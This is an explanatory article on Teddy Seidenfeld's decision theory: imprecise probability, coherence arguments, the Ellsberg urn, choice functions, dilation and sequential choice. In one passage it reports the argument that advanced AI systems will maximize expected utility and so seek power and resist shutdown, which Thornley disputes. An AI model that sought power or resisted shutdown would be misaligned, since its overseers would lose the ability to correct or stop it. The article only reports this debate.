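# Teddy Seidenfeld on imprecise probability and the limits of coherence arguments

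## Seidenfeld, expected utility and the arguments for it

Teddy Seidenfeld (born 1948) is an American philosopher and statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on the foundations of probability and decision theory, especially on what rationality requires of an agent's beliefs and preferences. The standard view, often called Bayesian, is that a rational agent has a single probability for every event and a single utility for every outcome, and prefers whichever option has the highest expected utility. Seidenfeld accepts much of the reasoning behind this view but rejects the view. He thinks a rational agent may hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and may therefore neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them.

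Seidenfeld's teachers were already working on imprecise probability. He recalls learning interval-valued probability from Henry Kyburg as an undergraduate at Rochester, then writing his doctoral thesis at Columbia under Isaac Levi, who was then developing a theory of "indeterminate" probability. The recollection comes from the interview that opens *Reflections on the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (2022), a volume in his honour edited by Augustin, Cozman and Wheeler. His collaboration with the Carnegie Mellon statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish began with a 1979 seminar on the work of the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, and the three were still meeting almost weekly forty years later.

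### Four axioms and a theorem

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. A ticket with a 30 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70 percent chance of one worth 2 has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Decision theorists usually defend this formula by deriving it from conditions on preferences that look much more modest. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives the usual four conditions, which apply to "prospects", meaning outcomes or lotteries over outcomes.

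Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who would rather go to the coast than the mountains satisfies it, and so does someone who would be equally happy with either. The requirement is not trivial, even though people faced with two options do end up picking one. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. If the dollar makes no difference, they were never indifferent and violate completeness because they have no ranking of the two.

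Transitivity requires that an agent who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, also likes tea at least as much as water. Preferences can violate this in ordinary cases. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount of each pair for health reasons. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. Completeness and transitivity together make up the ordering axiom, which says that all prospects fit into one ranked list, with ties allowed.

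Independence requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery between X and some third prospect Z to a lottery between Y and Z at the same odds. In Gustafsson's example, a coin toss decides between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. Adding travel money to the Freedonia trip should make the whole gamble better, because the Sylvania trip is unchanged. Only one trip will happen, so an outcome that is the same in both gambles should not affect the comparison between them.

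Continuity, finally, rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no odds can compensate for them. Take someone who prefers 100 dollars to 50 dollars, and 50 dollars to a broken leg. There must be some chance of the broken leg small enough that this person would risk it for the 100 dollars instead of taking the 50. There must also be a chance, short of certainty, large enough to make the 50 dollars preferable. (Anyone who crosses a busy road to reach a cheaper shop is making a trade of this sort.)

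The representation theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, connects these axioms to the formula. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent ranks every prospect by its expected utility. To construct the function, we assign utilities of 1 and 0 to the best and worst outcomes, say 100 dollars and nothing. Given ordering and independence, continuity guarantees that for any outcome in between, say 40 dollars, there is a probability of winning the 100 dollars at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 40. If that probability is 0.6, then 40 dollars has a utility of 0.6. Independence lets us substitute the gamble for the 40 dollars in any larger prospect, so every prospect reduces to an overall chance of the 100 dollars, which is its expected utility. A coin toss for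 40 dollars or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so this agent prefers it to a 25 percent chance of 100 dollars, even though the 25 percent chance pays more on average.

The theorem is about which preferences can be described in this way, and it doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything. It takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed that limitation with a set of axioms that let him derive both utilities and probabilities from preferences alone. In his system, ordering is postulate P1, and the counterpart of independence is P2, the "sure-thing principle".

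### Dutch books and money pumps

The case for expected utility now depends on the axioms, and someone who violates one may reasonably ask what is wrong with doing so. The usual reply is that an agent who violates the axiom will accept deals that together leave it worse off for certain. This is called a coherence argument, and there are two main kinds, one about degrees of belief and the other about preferences.

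A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the idea traces to a passing remark by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and de Finetti made it central to his theory. Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells the agent both tickets at those prices, the agent pays 1.20 and gets back 1, losing 0.20 whether or not it rains.

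| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain (cost 0.60) | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain (cost 0.60) | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The agent has paid 1.20 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one will pay 1. Each purchase was fair by the agent's own estimate, but the two estimates add up to more than 1, so it loses 0.20 whichever ticket pays. Prices that add up to less than 1 also guarantee a loss. If the agent values each ticket at 0.40, the bookmaker buys both from it for 0.80 and then collects 1. The general theorem is that any betting prices that break the rules of probability permit a book of this kind. In 1955 R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse, that prices which obey the rules do not permit such a book as long as the number of bets is finite.

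The case with prices of 0.40 also assumes that the agent will buy and sell each ticket at the same price. The bookmaker could buy at 0.40 only because of this assumption. An agent willing to buy either ticket at 0.40 or less, to sell either at 0.60 or more, and otherwise not to trade loses nothing to this bookmaker, even though it has no single probability for rain.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off by their own preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets the standard example in a dean's office in 1955, with three job contracts available: a full professorship at 5,000 dollars (A), an associate professorship at 5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at 6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is then large. Holding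 A, the candidate pays the dean 20 dollars to exchange it for C, another 20 to exchange C for B, and another 20 to exchange B for A. The candidate now has the original contract back but is 60 dollars poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

*Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that this argument is not very convincing as it stands. A candidate who knows the dean's whole scheme can reason backwards. The candidate would accept the third trade, so accepting the second means ending up with A minus the bribes. The candidate prefers C to that, and so stops after the first trade, having paid once for a contract that is better by the candidate's own preferences.

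A different sequence of offers exploits a candidate who looks ahead. The dean first offers to let the candidate pay a small sum and keep A, with no further offers. If the candidate declines, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if the candidate declines that too, the dean offers C in exchange for A. At the last step the candidate would take C. Declining B at the middle step therefore means ending up with C, so the candidate would take B. Declining to pay at the start then means ending up with B, so the candidate pays, because they prefer A to B even after the payment. The candidate knew every offer in advance and still paid to keep A, which they could have kept for free by declining them all.

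If the candidate has cyclic preferences, the only ways out I can find here are to choose against some preference or to take account of offers already refused.

 

A cycle violates transitivity, so this pump doesn't support the other axioms. The book offers separate pumps for completeness and independence, but only something close to a pump for continuity.

### The Ellsberg urn

The best-known challenge to the axioms involves no trickery at all. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), imagines an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. There are four bets, with payoffs in dollars:

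| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ellsberg had people choose between I and II, and then between III and IV. Very often, they chose both I over II and IV over III. I and IV are attractive because their chances are known (one third and two thirds), whereas the chances of II and III depend on the unknown mix.

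No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Let 100 dollars have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. Preferring I to II means red is more probable than black. Preferring IV to III means black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and subtracting the probability of yellow from both sides makes black more probable than red.

The clash with the sure-thing principle is just as direct. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. Change that shared payment from 0 to 100 and the first pair turns into the second. If a shared payment should not matter, whoever prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. (Independence as stated above needs a little more before it conflicts with the pattern. Gustafsson points out that the agent must also prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, or the reverse, on the supposition that the ball is not yellow.)

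Ellsberg's evidence was informal, gathered by his own account under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". He was interested in what people did after they had seen the conflict. Some changed their choices to fit the axioms. A number of others, whom he thought both sophisticated and reasonable, kept their choices, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him. Their persistence does not prove that the choices were rational, but it makes them hard to dismiss as careless mistakes.

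### Giving up independence or giving up ordering

An *Editors' Note* in *Economics and Philosophy* (1988) describes two main ways to revise the theory in response: give up independence, or weaken ordering so that preferences need not be complete. The urn shows how they differ. The probability of black may be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the expected payoffs are about $33 for bet I, between $0 and $67 for bet II, between $33 and $100 for bet III, and $67 for bet IV.

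Someone who gives up independence can still rank all four bets in one list, for example by their lowest expected payoff, a rule known as Γ-maximin. These payoffs are 33 for I, 0 for II, 33 for III and 67 for IV, which reproduces the common choices. But the shared payment on yellow now affects which bet ranks higher. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, lists many authors who relax independence in some form, among them Paul Samuelson, Mark Machina, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with their prospect theory.

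An agent who gives up ordering has no preference between bets I and II, because I does better than II under some of the possible probabilities and worse under others. The same is true of III and IV. Levi's rule of E-admissibility permits either choice in each pair, so taking I and later IV reveals no preferences that could conflict. Seidenfeld makes the underlying assumption explicit when he writes that the Ellsberg choices violate Savage's postulate "if we grant that choice reveals preference".

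Independence still holds on this approach. The agent prefers X to Y only when X has the higher expected utility under every probability in its set. Mixing both with Z at the same known odds shrinks the difference between their expected utilities by the same factor under each probability and never changes its sign, so it can't create or remove a preference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many think rationality does not require completeness, though most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring that an agent could fill in its missing preferences without breaking the other rules. An agent with a set of probabilities can do this by choosing any one of them and ranking everything by it.

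Seidenfeld gives up ordering and keeps independence. In 1988 he argued that agents who drop independence fall into a kind of incoherence when they make decisions in sequence, and that Levi's way of dropping ordering avoids it. Edward McClennen, who would give up independence, and Peter Hammond, who would not weaken any of the axioms, both replied in the same journal issue. A more recent debate about artificial intelligence concerns the same axioms. Thornley attacks the argument that agents that do not act as expected utility maximizers will pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards, that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not do this, and that such systems will therefore act as expected utility maximizers. People who accept this argument often go on to predict that the systems will seek power and resist being shut down. Completeness is one of the axioms the argument requires,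 and it is the one that Seidenfeld's agents do not satisfy.

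## Preferences represented by a set of probabilities

Two people can each satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still be unable to form a group that satisfies them. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved this in 1989, and the result shaped their later theory of incomplete preferences.

### Two Bayesians with no compromise

Suppose Anna and Ben must choose together between two options that can give them a car, a bicycle or nothing. Both like the car best and getting nothing least, so we assign these utilities of 1 and 0. Anna gives rain a probability of 0.2 and the bicycle a utility of 0.2. For Ben both numbers are 0.8. Option X gives them the bicycle if it rains and a 40 percent chance of the car if it stays dry. Option Y gives them a 60 percent chance of the car if it rains and the bicycle if it stays dry.

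| | Probability of rain | Utility of bicycle | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Halfway between them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Anna and Ben both prefer X, but the compromise ranks Y above X. Every other compromise also violates at least one strict preference they share, according to the 1989 theorem that *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) takes as its starting point. The theorem concerns two Bayesians who have different probabilities and different utilities but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. The only probability/utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own. If the group must also side with one member whenever the other is indifferent, even those two pairs fail.

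The reason is that an option's expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. A compromise that respects every shared strict preference has to value each option at a weighted average of Anna's value and Ben's, with the same weights throughout. With equal weights, the compromise gives rain a probability of 0.5 and the bicycle a utility of 0.5, so it values "the bicycle if it rains, otherwise nothing" at 0.25. But Anna values that option at 0.04 and Ben at 0.64, which average to 0.34. For weights w and 1 − w, the gap between the average and the compromise's value is w(1 − w) times the difference in their probabilities times the difference in their utilities. It disappears only if one person gets all the weight, or if the two agree about the rain or about the bicycle. People who differ only in their beliefs, or only in their values, can therefore compromise. A 1991 follow-up, *Shared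 Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive even if a prize's value can depend on the circumstances.

Anna and Ben can avoid the problem by keeping the preferences they share and leaving the rest open. As a group they prefer X to Y, but they have no preference between the bicycle and a 50 percent chance of the car. One person torn between Anna's outlook and Ben's is in the same position. Levi had already proposed treating groups and divided individuals alike. In *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, Seidenfeld counts as an advantage of sets of probabilities that they allow a single standard of rationality to cover both.

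On this view the set itself represents the preferences, and is not a rough measurement of one hidden probability. Levi called a probability "imprecise" if the agent is committed to a definite number that nobody has fully worked out, and "indeterminate" if the agent has no such commitment. Most of the literature uses "imprecise" for both. Anna and Ben's group is indeterminate in Levi's sense, because it has no single probability of rain that more careful questioning could uncover.

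### What the 1995 theorem assumes and delivers

Statisticians who worry about the choice of a prior often start with a collection of priors and check whether they all lead to the same conclusion. The 1995 theorem instead derives the set of probabilities and utilities from an agent's incomplete preferences.

The options are "horse lotteries", which Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. A horse lottery assigns a lottery over prizes to each possible state of the world, as X and Y do for rain and dry weather. Seidenfeld and his colleagues make three assumptions about strict preference between these options. First, it is a "strict partial order", meaning that it is transitive and the agent never strictly prefers an option to itself. Second, it satisfies independence. Third, it satisfies a continuity condition on limits. Suppose the agent prefers each option in one sequence to its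 counterpart in another. If the agent also prefers some option N to the limit of the better sequence, then the agent prefers N to the limit of the worse one. A mirror-image condition covers options ranked below the limits.

They could not use the ordinary continuity axiom. Someone may be sure that the bicycle is better than nothing and worse than the car, but have no more definite view of its value. The ordinary axiom requires this person to prefer some gamble between the car and nothing, with less than certainty of the car, to the bicycle. No such gamble exists, because the bicycle's utility might be anything between 0 (nothing) and 1 (the car). Yet the set of all those utilities describes the person's preferences exactly.

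Since the agent may lack a preference without being indifferent, indifference needs its own definition. The agent is indifferent between two options if substituting one for the other in a larger gamble never changes whether the agent has a preference between that gamble and something else. By this definition, the agent is not indifferent between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

The three assumptions imply that there is a set of utility functions over whole options. For gambles with finitely many prizes, the agent prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set ranks the first higher. The set is convex, meaning any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it.

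To split each function into a probability for the states and a utility for the prizes, Seidenfeld and colleagues need two further axioms, which require, roughly, that the agent's preferences between prizes stay the same whichever state they come in. Even then, they can guarantee only "almost state-independent" utilities. For any finite list of prizes and any small margin, say 0.01, some probability/utility pair fits the preferences and keeps each prize's utility constant to within 0.01 across states with a total probability of at least 0.99.

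The example of Anna and Ben can show why exact constancy may be impossible. Only Anna's pair and Ben's pair exactly fit the preferences they share. We can add two strict preferences to these, one for the bicycle over a 20 percent chance of the car, and one for an 80 percent chance of the car over the bicycle. Neither pair fits the enlarged preferences, because Anna is indifferent in the first comparison and Ben in the second. The enlarged preferences still satisfy all five axioms. The 1995 paper uses a case of this form, with different numbers, to show that its axioms do not guarantee a fully state-independent utility.

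The example of Anna and Ben also shows why the set of probability/utility pairs need not be convex, although the set of functions over whole options is. The function halfway between Anna's and Ben's assigns 0.34 to the bicycle-if-it-rains. This is a legitimate value for the option, but no single probability of rain and utility for the bicycle produce both it and the other averages. The set of probability/utility pairs therefore contains only Anna's pair and Ben's, with none between them.

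### Levi's objection

Levi wanted an agent to have a convex set of probabilities and a convex set of utilities, and to combine every member of one with every member of the other. Anna and Ben's group would then consider every probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8 together with every utility of the bicycle from 0.2 to 0.8. Because these combinations include the halfway pair, the group no longer has to prefer X to Y, even though both Anna and Ben do.

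Levi had defended this rule partly by appeal to unanimity, and the 1989 theorem put that defence in doubt. He answered in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*. One can keep convexity by limiting the kinds of unanimous preference a group must respect, an approach Seidenfeld and his colleagues trace to a 1990 paper by Levi. They call this "a move we are not willing to make". Seidenfeld has speculated that Levi's position originated in his studies for the rabbinate, when Levi concluded that even a proof of God's existence would not establish what anyone ought to do. Levi went on separating facts from values in his decision theory.

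Anna and Ben's agreement looks fragile. Anna likes X because she expects dry weather and would rather have a 40 percent chance of the car than the bicycle. Ben likes it because he expects rain and would rather have the bicycle than a 60 percent chance of the car. If both came to believe, after seeing a forecast, that rain has a probability of 0.5, Anna would value X at 0.3 and Y at 0.4, Ben would value X at 0.6 and Y at 0.7, and both would switch to Y. This favours Levi's view that such a preference need not bind the group. But if they have to choose before seeing a forecast, taking Y means choosing an option that each of them expects to be worse.

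### One menu under three rules

A set of probabilities does not by itself determine what to choose. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (2007, with a journal version in 2010), compare three decision rules on a small example. The probability of an event E ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and the utilities are fixed. Option A pays 1 if E happens, B pays 1 if it does not, and C pays 0.4 regardless.

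| | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 | no | yes | yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | no | yes | yes |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | yes | no | yes |

Γ-maximin selects C, which has the highest minimum. E-admissibility allows only options that are best under at least one probability in the set. A is worth at least 0.5 if the probability of E is 0.5 or more, and B is worth more than 0.5 otherwise, so C is never best. Maximality excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability. C is better than A when the probability of E is below 0.4 and better than B when it is above 0.6, so maximality does not exclude C, and all three options remain.

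Under E-admissibility, the agent's choices between pairs do not determine this result. The agent may choose either option from any pair of A, B and C, but C is inadmissible when all three are available. If C's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent may still choose either option from each pair, but C becomes admissible on the full menu too, because it is now best whenever the probability of E is between 0.4 and 0.6.

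C is worse than tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B. The toss gives a 50 percent chance of winning 1 whether or not E happens, for an expected payoff of 0.5, while C pays 0.4. David Pearce proved more generally in 1984 that, on a finite menu, an option that is best under no probability is worse in every state than some random mixture of the other options. This counts against maximality, which permits C until someone adds the coin toss to the menu. The objection is weaker if the agent has no way to randomize, because no available option is then better than C in every state.

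Γ-maximin would also select the coin toss if it were available, but it violates independence here, as it did with Ellsberg's urn. Let B+ be B with an extra 0.01 in either case. Γ-maximin ranks B+ above A, since B+ has a lowest expected utility of 0.26 and A has 0.25. If each is mixed half and half with B, the preference reverses, because the mixture containing A has a lowest expected utility of 0.5 and the one containing B+ has 0.255.

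### Choice functions

Because pairwise preferences leave out information, Seidenfeld and colleagues take choices from whole menus as basic. A choice function assigns to each menu the options that the agent considers admissible. It is coherent if, for some set of probability/utility pairs, the admissible options in each menu are exactly those that maximize expected utility for at least one pair in the set. This is E-admissibility without Levi's convexity requirement.

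They give axioms that every coherent choice function satisfies. Adding options to a menu never makes a rejected option admissible, and neither does removing other rejected options. Independence holds for menus as well as for single options. If an agent would reject an option when randomizing is allowed, the agent must also reject it when randomizing isn't allowed. Maximality violates this axiom in the case of C. Any choice function that satisfies the axioms, along with a continuity condition and a dominance condition, can be represented by a set of pairs, again with almost state-independent utilities.

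The gain over pairwise preference is that any two different sets of probabilities lead to different choices on some menu. Compare an agent whose probabilities for E fill the range from 0.25 to 0.75 with a panel of two experts, one at 0.25 and the other at 0.75. Their strict preferences between pairs are identical, since an option that is better at both ends of the range is better everywhere in between. Now offer each of them three options:

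- 0.3 for certain
- 1 if E happens
- 3/7 if E does not happen

If E has a probability of exactly 0.3, all three options are worth 0.3. If the probability is higher, the bet on E is worth more than 0.3, and if it is lower, the bet against E is worth more than 0.3. The sure 0.3 is therefore admissible only for someone whose set contains the probability 0.3. The agent with the full range may take it, but the panel must reject it. The general proof builds a menu of this kind for any probability over finitely many states.

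This precision matters if the experts agree that two events are independent. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* takes an example from Jeffrey in which one distribution gives each of two independent events a probability of 1/3 and another gives each of them 2/3. In an equal mixture of the two distributions, each event has a probability of 1/2, but the probability of both is (1/9 + 4/9)/2 = 5/18, which is more than the 1/4 that independence requires. A convex set containing both distributions therefore includes some under which the events are correlated, though neither expert thinks they are.

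De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, illustrate the issue with a patient in Brussels and the weather at the South Pole. Suppose Jeffrey's numbers apply to a polar storm and to the patient having a certain illness. One treatment is worth 1 if the patient has the illness and 0 otherwise, and the other is worth the reverse. Halfway between the two experts' probabilities, each treatment has an expected utility of 1/2, but choosing between them based on the weather has an expected utility of 5/9. An agent with the convex set may therefore pay a little under 1/18 for a polar weather report before treating the patient. By either expert's own probabilities this is a waste, because the better treatment is worth 2/3 and the weather-based plan only 5/9. Seidenfeld requires that the agent never pay for such a report. De Bock and de Cooman conclude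 that this requirement has very strong consequences and might be used to argue for E-admissibility.

De Bock and De Cooman's earlier work relied on pairwise preferences, and they credit Seidenfeld with persuading them to move to choice functions. In *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability* (2019), they interpret the rejection of an option to mean that the agent strictly prefers at least one other option on the menu, without specifying which. For example, an agent who rejects C from a menu of A, B and C holds that A or B is better than C. A list of pairwise preferences can't express that "or". They show that a set of preference orders can represent any choice function that meets their basic axioms, and that further conditions on mixing and continuity turn the set of orders into a set of probabilities.

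### Dilation

An agent who updates a set of probabilities on new information can get strange results. Suppose again that the probability of E is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and that someone tosses a fair coin independent of E. The result is a match if the coin lands heads and E happens, or if it lands tails and E does not. If E has probability q, the probability of a match is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is exactly 0.5 whatever q is.

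The agent now sees the coin. If it landed heads, there is a match exactly when E happens, so the probability of a match is between 0.25 and 0.75. If it landed tails, there is a match exactly when E does not happen, and the range is the same. The agent's precise probability for a match was therefore certain to become imprecise, whichever way the coin fell. Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman analysed this phenomenon, called dilation, in 1993 and characterized the sets of probabilities that are prone to it.

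The main objection concerns the value of evidence. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out that dilation conflicts with Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose the agent can pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a match. Before seeing the coin, it expects a profit of 0.1 under every probability in its set. Afterwards, the expected profit ranges from −0.15 to 0.35, and the agent no longer prefers buying to not buying. An agent who follows Γ-maximin would refuse the ticket after either result, and might pay not to see the coin. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) states the general worry that agents with imprecise probabilities do not value evidence.

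Part of the answer is that the coin is relevant to the match after all. Seidenfeld's Carnegie Mellon University profile, *Teddy Seidenfeld*, describes dilation in terms of a group of experts whose disagreement is certain to grow when they share new evidence. Suppose one expert gives E a probability of 0.25 and another gives it 0.75. Before the toss, both give a match 0.5, because the coin is equally likely to match whether or not E is true. If the coin lands heads, there is a match exactly when E is true, so their probabilities for a match become 0.25 and 0.75. Neither expert has reasoned badly, and the earlier 0.5 didn't reflect any knowledge of E.

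This explains the widening, but it does not restore Good's theorem, and the agent with the ticket may still forgo a purchase that looked good under every probability before the toss. Molinari offers a different account of valuing evidence, on which a rational agent defers to the opinions it would have if it were better informed. He shows that rational agents with imprecise probabilities defer in this way. His result answers the charge that they disregard evidence, but it does not answer the objection that the agent with the ticket may forgo the purchase.

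Some of the trouble may also come from how the agent updates. The calculation above applies Bayes' rule to each probability in the set separately. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, stress that an agent with a set of probabilities can choose among several updating rules, which often lead to incompatible conclusions and can have several unsettling effects, including dilation.

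Seidenfeld returned to updating in *Learning and total evidence with imprecise probabilities* (2022), written with Ruobin Gong and others. It deals with cases in which agents can identify everything they have learned but can't give it a precise probability. One of its four case studies is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and the player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the player a switch. If he opens door 3, the player's total evidence is that door 3 has no car behind it and that the host chose to open it. How much the player learns from that choice depends on what the host does when the car is behind door 1 and he can open either of the others.

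Let r be the unknown chance that he then opens door 3. After he opens it, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is r/(1 + r), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The range is the same if he opens door 2. So the player's probability for door 1, which was exactly 1/3, dilates whichever door the host opens. The decision is still easy, because switching wins with a probability of at least 1/2 for every value of r.

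## Sequential choice without independence or without ordering

A decision is in normal form if the agent settles on a whole plan in advance, and in extensive form if the agent makes each choice only as it arrives. The difference doesn't matter for an expected utility maximizer who updates by Bayes' rule. A plan's expected utility is a weighted average of its expected utilities given each thing the agent might learn, so the best plan consists of the best choice in each case. For other agents, the plan they prefer in advance can differ from the choices they prefer later. An agent who follows Γ-maximin, for example, may want a ticket on a match before seeing the coin and refuse it after either result.

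In 1988, Seidenfeld found an incoherence in the extensive-form choices of agents who keep ordering but give up independence. The agents in his argument predict their own later choices and take them into account.

### A swap between equals

Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, explains the argument using preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. The agent prefers a sure 1 million dollars to a gamble, G, with a 10/11 chance of 5 million. But it also prefers a 10 percent chance of 5 million to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. Many people have both preferences, which together violate independence because a 10 percent chance of 5 million is the same as an 11 percent chance of playing G.

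Now let the agent go left or right before a draw that has an 11 percent chance of success.

| | Draw succeeds (11%) | Draw fails (89%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Choose $1 million or G | Nothing |
| Right | Choose G or nothing, and pay $10 either way | Pay $10 |

The agent reasons backwards from the last choice, a method decision theorists call "sophisticated" choice. On the left it would take the million, so going left amounts to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. On the right it would take G, so going right amounts to a 10 percent chance of 5 million, less 10 dollars. The agent prefers the second option, so it goes right.

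The agent values some sum of money, perhaps 650,000 dollars, exactly as much as G. Suppose this sum replaces G on the right. An agent who has gone right and won the draw would not care about the replacement. But going right then amounts to an 11 percent chance of 650,000 dollars, less 10 dollars, while the left offers the same chance of a million, so the agent goes left. Going right was admissible before the swap and is inadmissible after it, although the agent is indifferent between the swapped options at the point where it would choose them. Seidenfeld's requirement of sequential coherence forbids this.

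Before the swap, the agent who goes right will also regret it for a while. If the draw fails, it has lost 10 dollars for nothing. If the draw succeeds, it can have G less 10 dollars, but going left would have offered a million, which it prefers. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen answers that the regret need not last, because an agent who goes on to win 5 million with G knows that it would have taken the 1 million on the left. Seidenfeld's charge of incoherence rests on the swap, not on this regret.

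Γ-maximin fails the same test. Suppose again that the probability of E is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, that A pays 1 if E happens, and that B pays 1 if it does not. A plan that yields A if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails is worth 0.5 under every probability. Once the coin has landed, the lowest expected utility of either bet is 0.25, so an agent using Γ-maximin is indifferent between the bet it holds and a sure 0.25. But replacing both bets with a sure 0.25 halves the value of the plan. Before the coin is tossed, the agent would prefer the original plan to a sure 0.40, but would prefer a sure 0.40 to the plan with both bets replaced.

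### How Levi's agents pass the test

An agent who follows E-admissibility is indifferent between two options only if they have the same expected utility under every probability in its set. It is not indifferent between A and a sure 0.25, because A may be worth as much as 0.75. If the agent is indifferent between two options, swapping them at a later choice leaves the plan's expected utility unchanged under every probability, so an admissible plan stays admissible. The two approaches do differ here, but partly because Levi's agent is so rarely indifferent. It need not value A at any sure sum, as an agent with a continuous ordering must.

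Seidenfeld has also compared the rules on a tree in which information has a price. The agent can pay 0.40 now for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin matches E, or for one that pays 1 if it does not. Or it can look at the coin first, and then either buy one of these tickets for 0.35 or take 0.05 and buy nothing.

| | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy either ticket now | 0.10 | 0.10 |
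| See the coin, then buy a ticket | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| See the coin, then take the money | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last two rows give the figures after the coin has landed. An agent using Γ-maximin would then take the 0.05. The agent foresees this, so it buys before the toss, for a gain of 0.10. Both tickets are 0.05 cheaper after the toss, so the agent is turning down information that it would be paid 0.05 to receive.

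E-admissibility rules out taking the 0.05, so the agent waits. Whatever the probability of E, one of the two tickets is worth at least 0.5 after the toss, for a gain of at least 0.15. The agent can plan to buy the match ticket however the coin lands, or to pick a ticket at random after the toss, and either plan is worth 0.15 under every probability. But the advantage of waiting depends on what the agent expects to do later. E-admissibility would also permit it to buy whichever ticket had become a bet on E, and an agent who always did that could expect anything from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.40.

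E-admissibility does less well in a tree from Seidenfeld's 2007 tutorial, *Decision Theories for Some IPs*. The agent can take nothing, or watch the coin and then choose between a free match ticket and a sure 0.4. There is no reverse ticket. Before the toss, the match ticket is worth 0.5 under every probability, so an agent choosing a whole plan would choose the ticket. After heads, the ticket is a bet on E, and the sure 0.4 is better if E has a probability below 0.4. After tails, the ticket is a bet against E, and the 0.4 is better if E has a probability above 0.6. E-admissibility permits either choice. Levi allowed agents to settle such choices by comparing worst cases, and an agent who does so takes the 0.4 whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, that outcome was worse than the ticket under every probability, so the agent would have paid 0.05 to commit itself to the ticket.

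The missing ticket explains the change. A sure 0.4 is never best on a menu that contains bets both for and against E, but it can be best when the menu contains only one of those bets. Sequential coherence doesn't help, because it concerns swapping one option for another when the agent is indifferent between them, and the agent is not indifferent between the ticket and the 0.4. Sequential coherence doesn't guarantee that an agent who chooses step by step will carry out the best plan, or that the agent will welcome free information.

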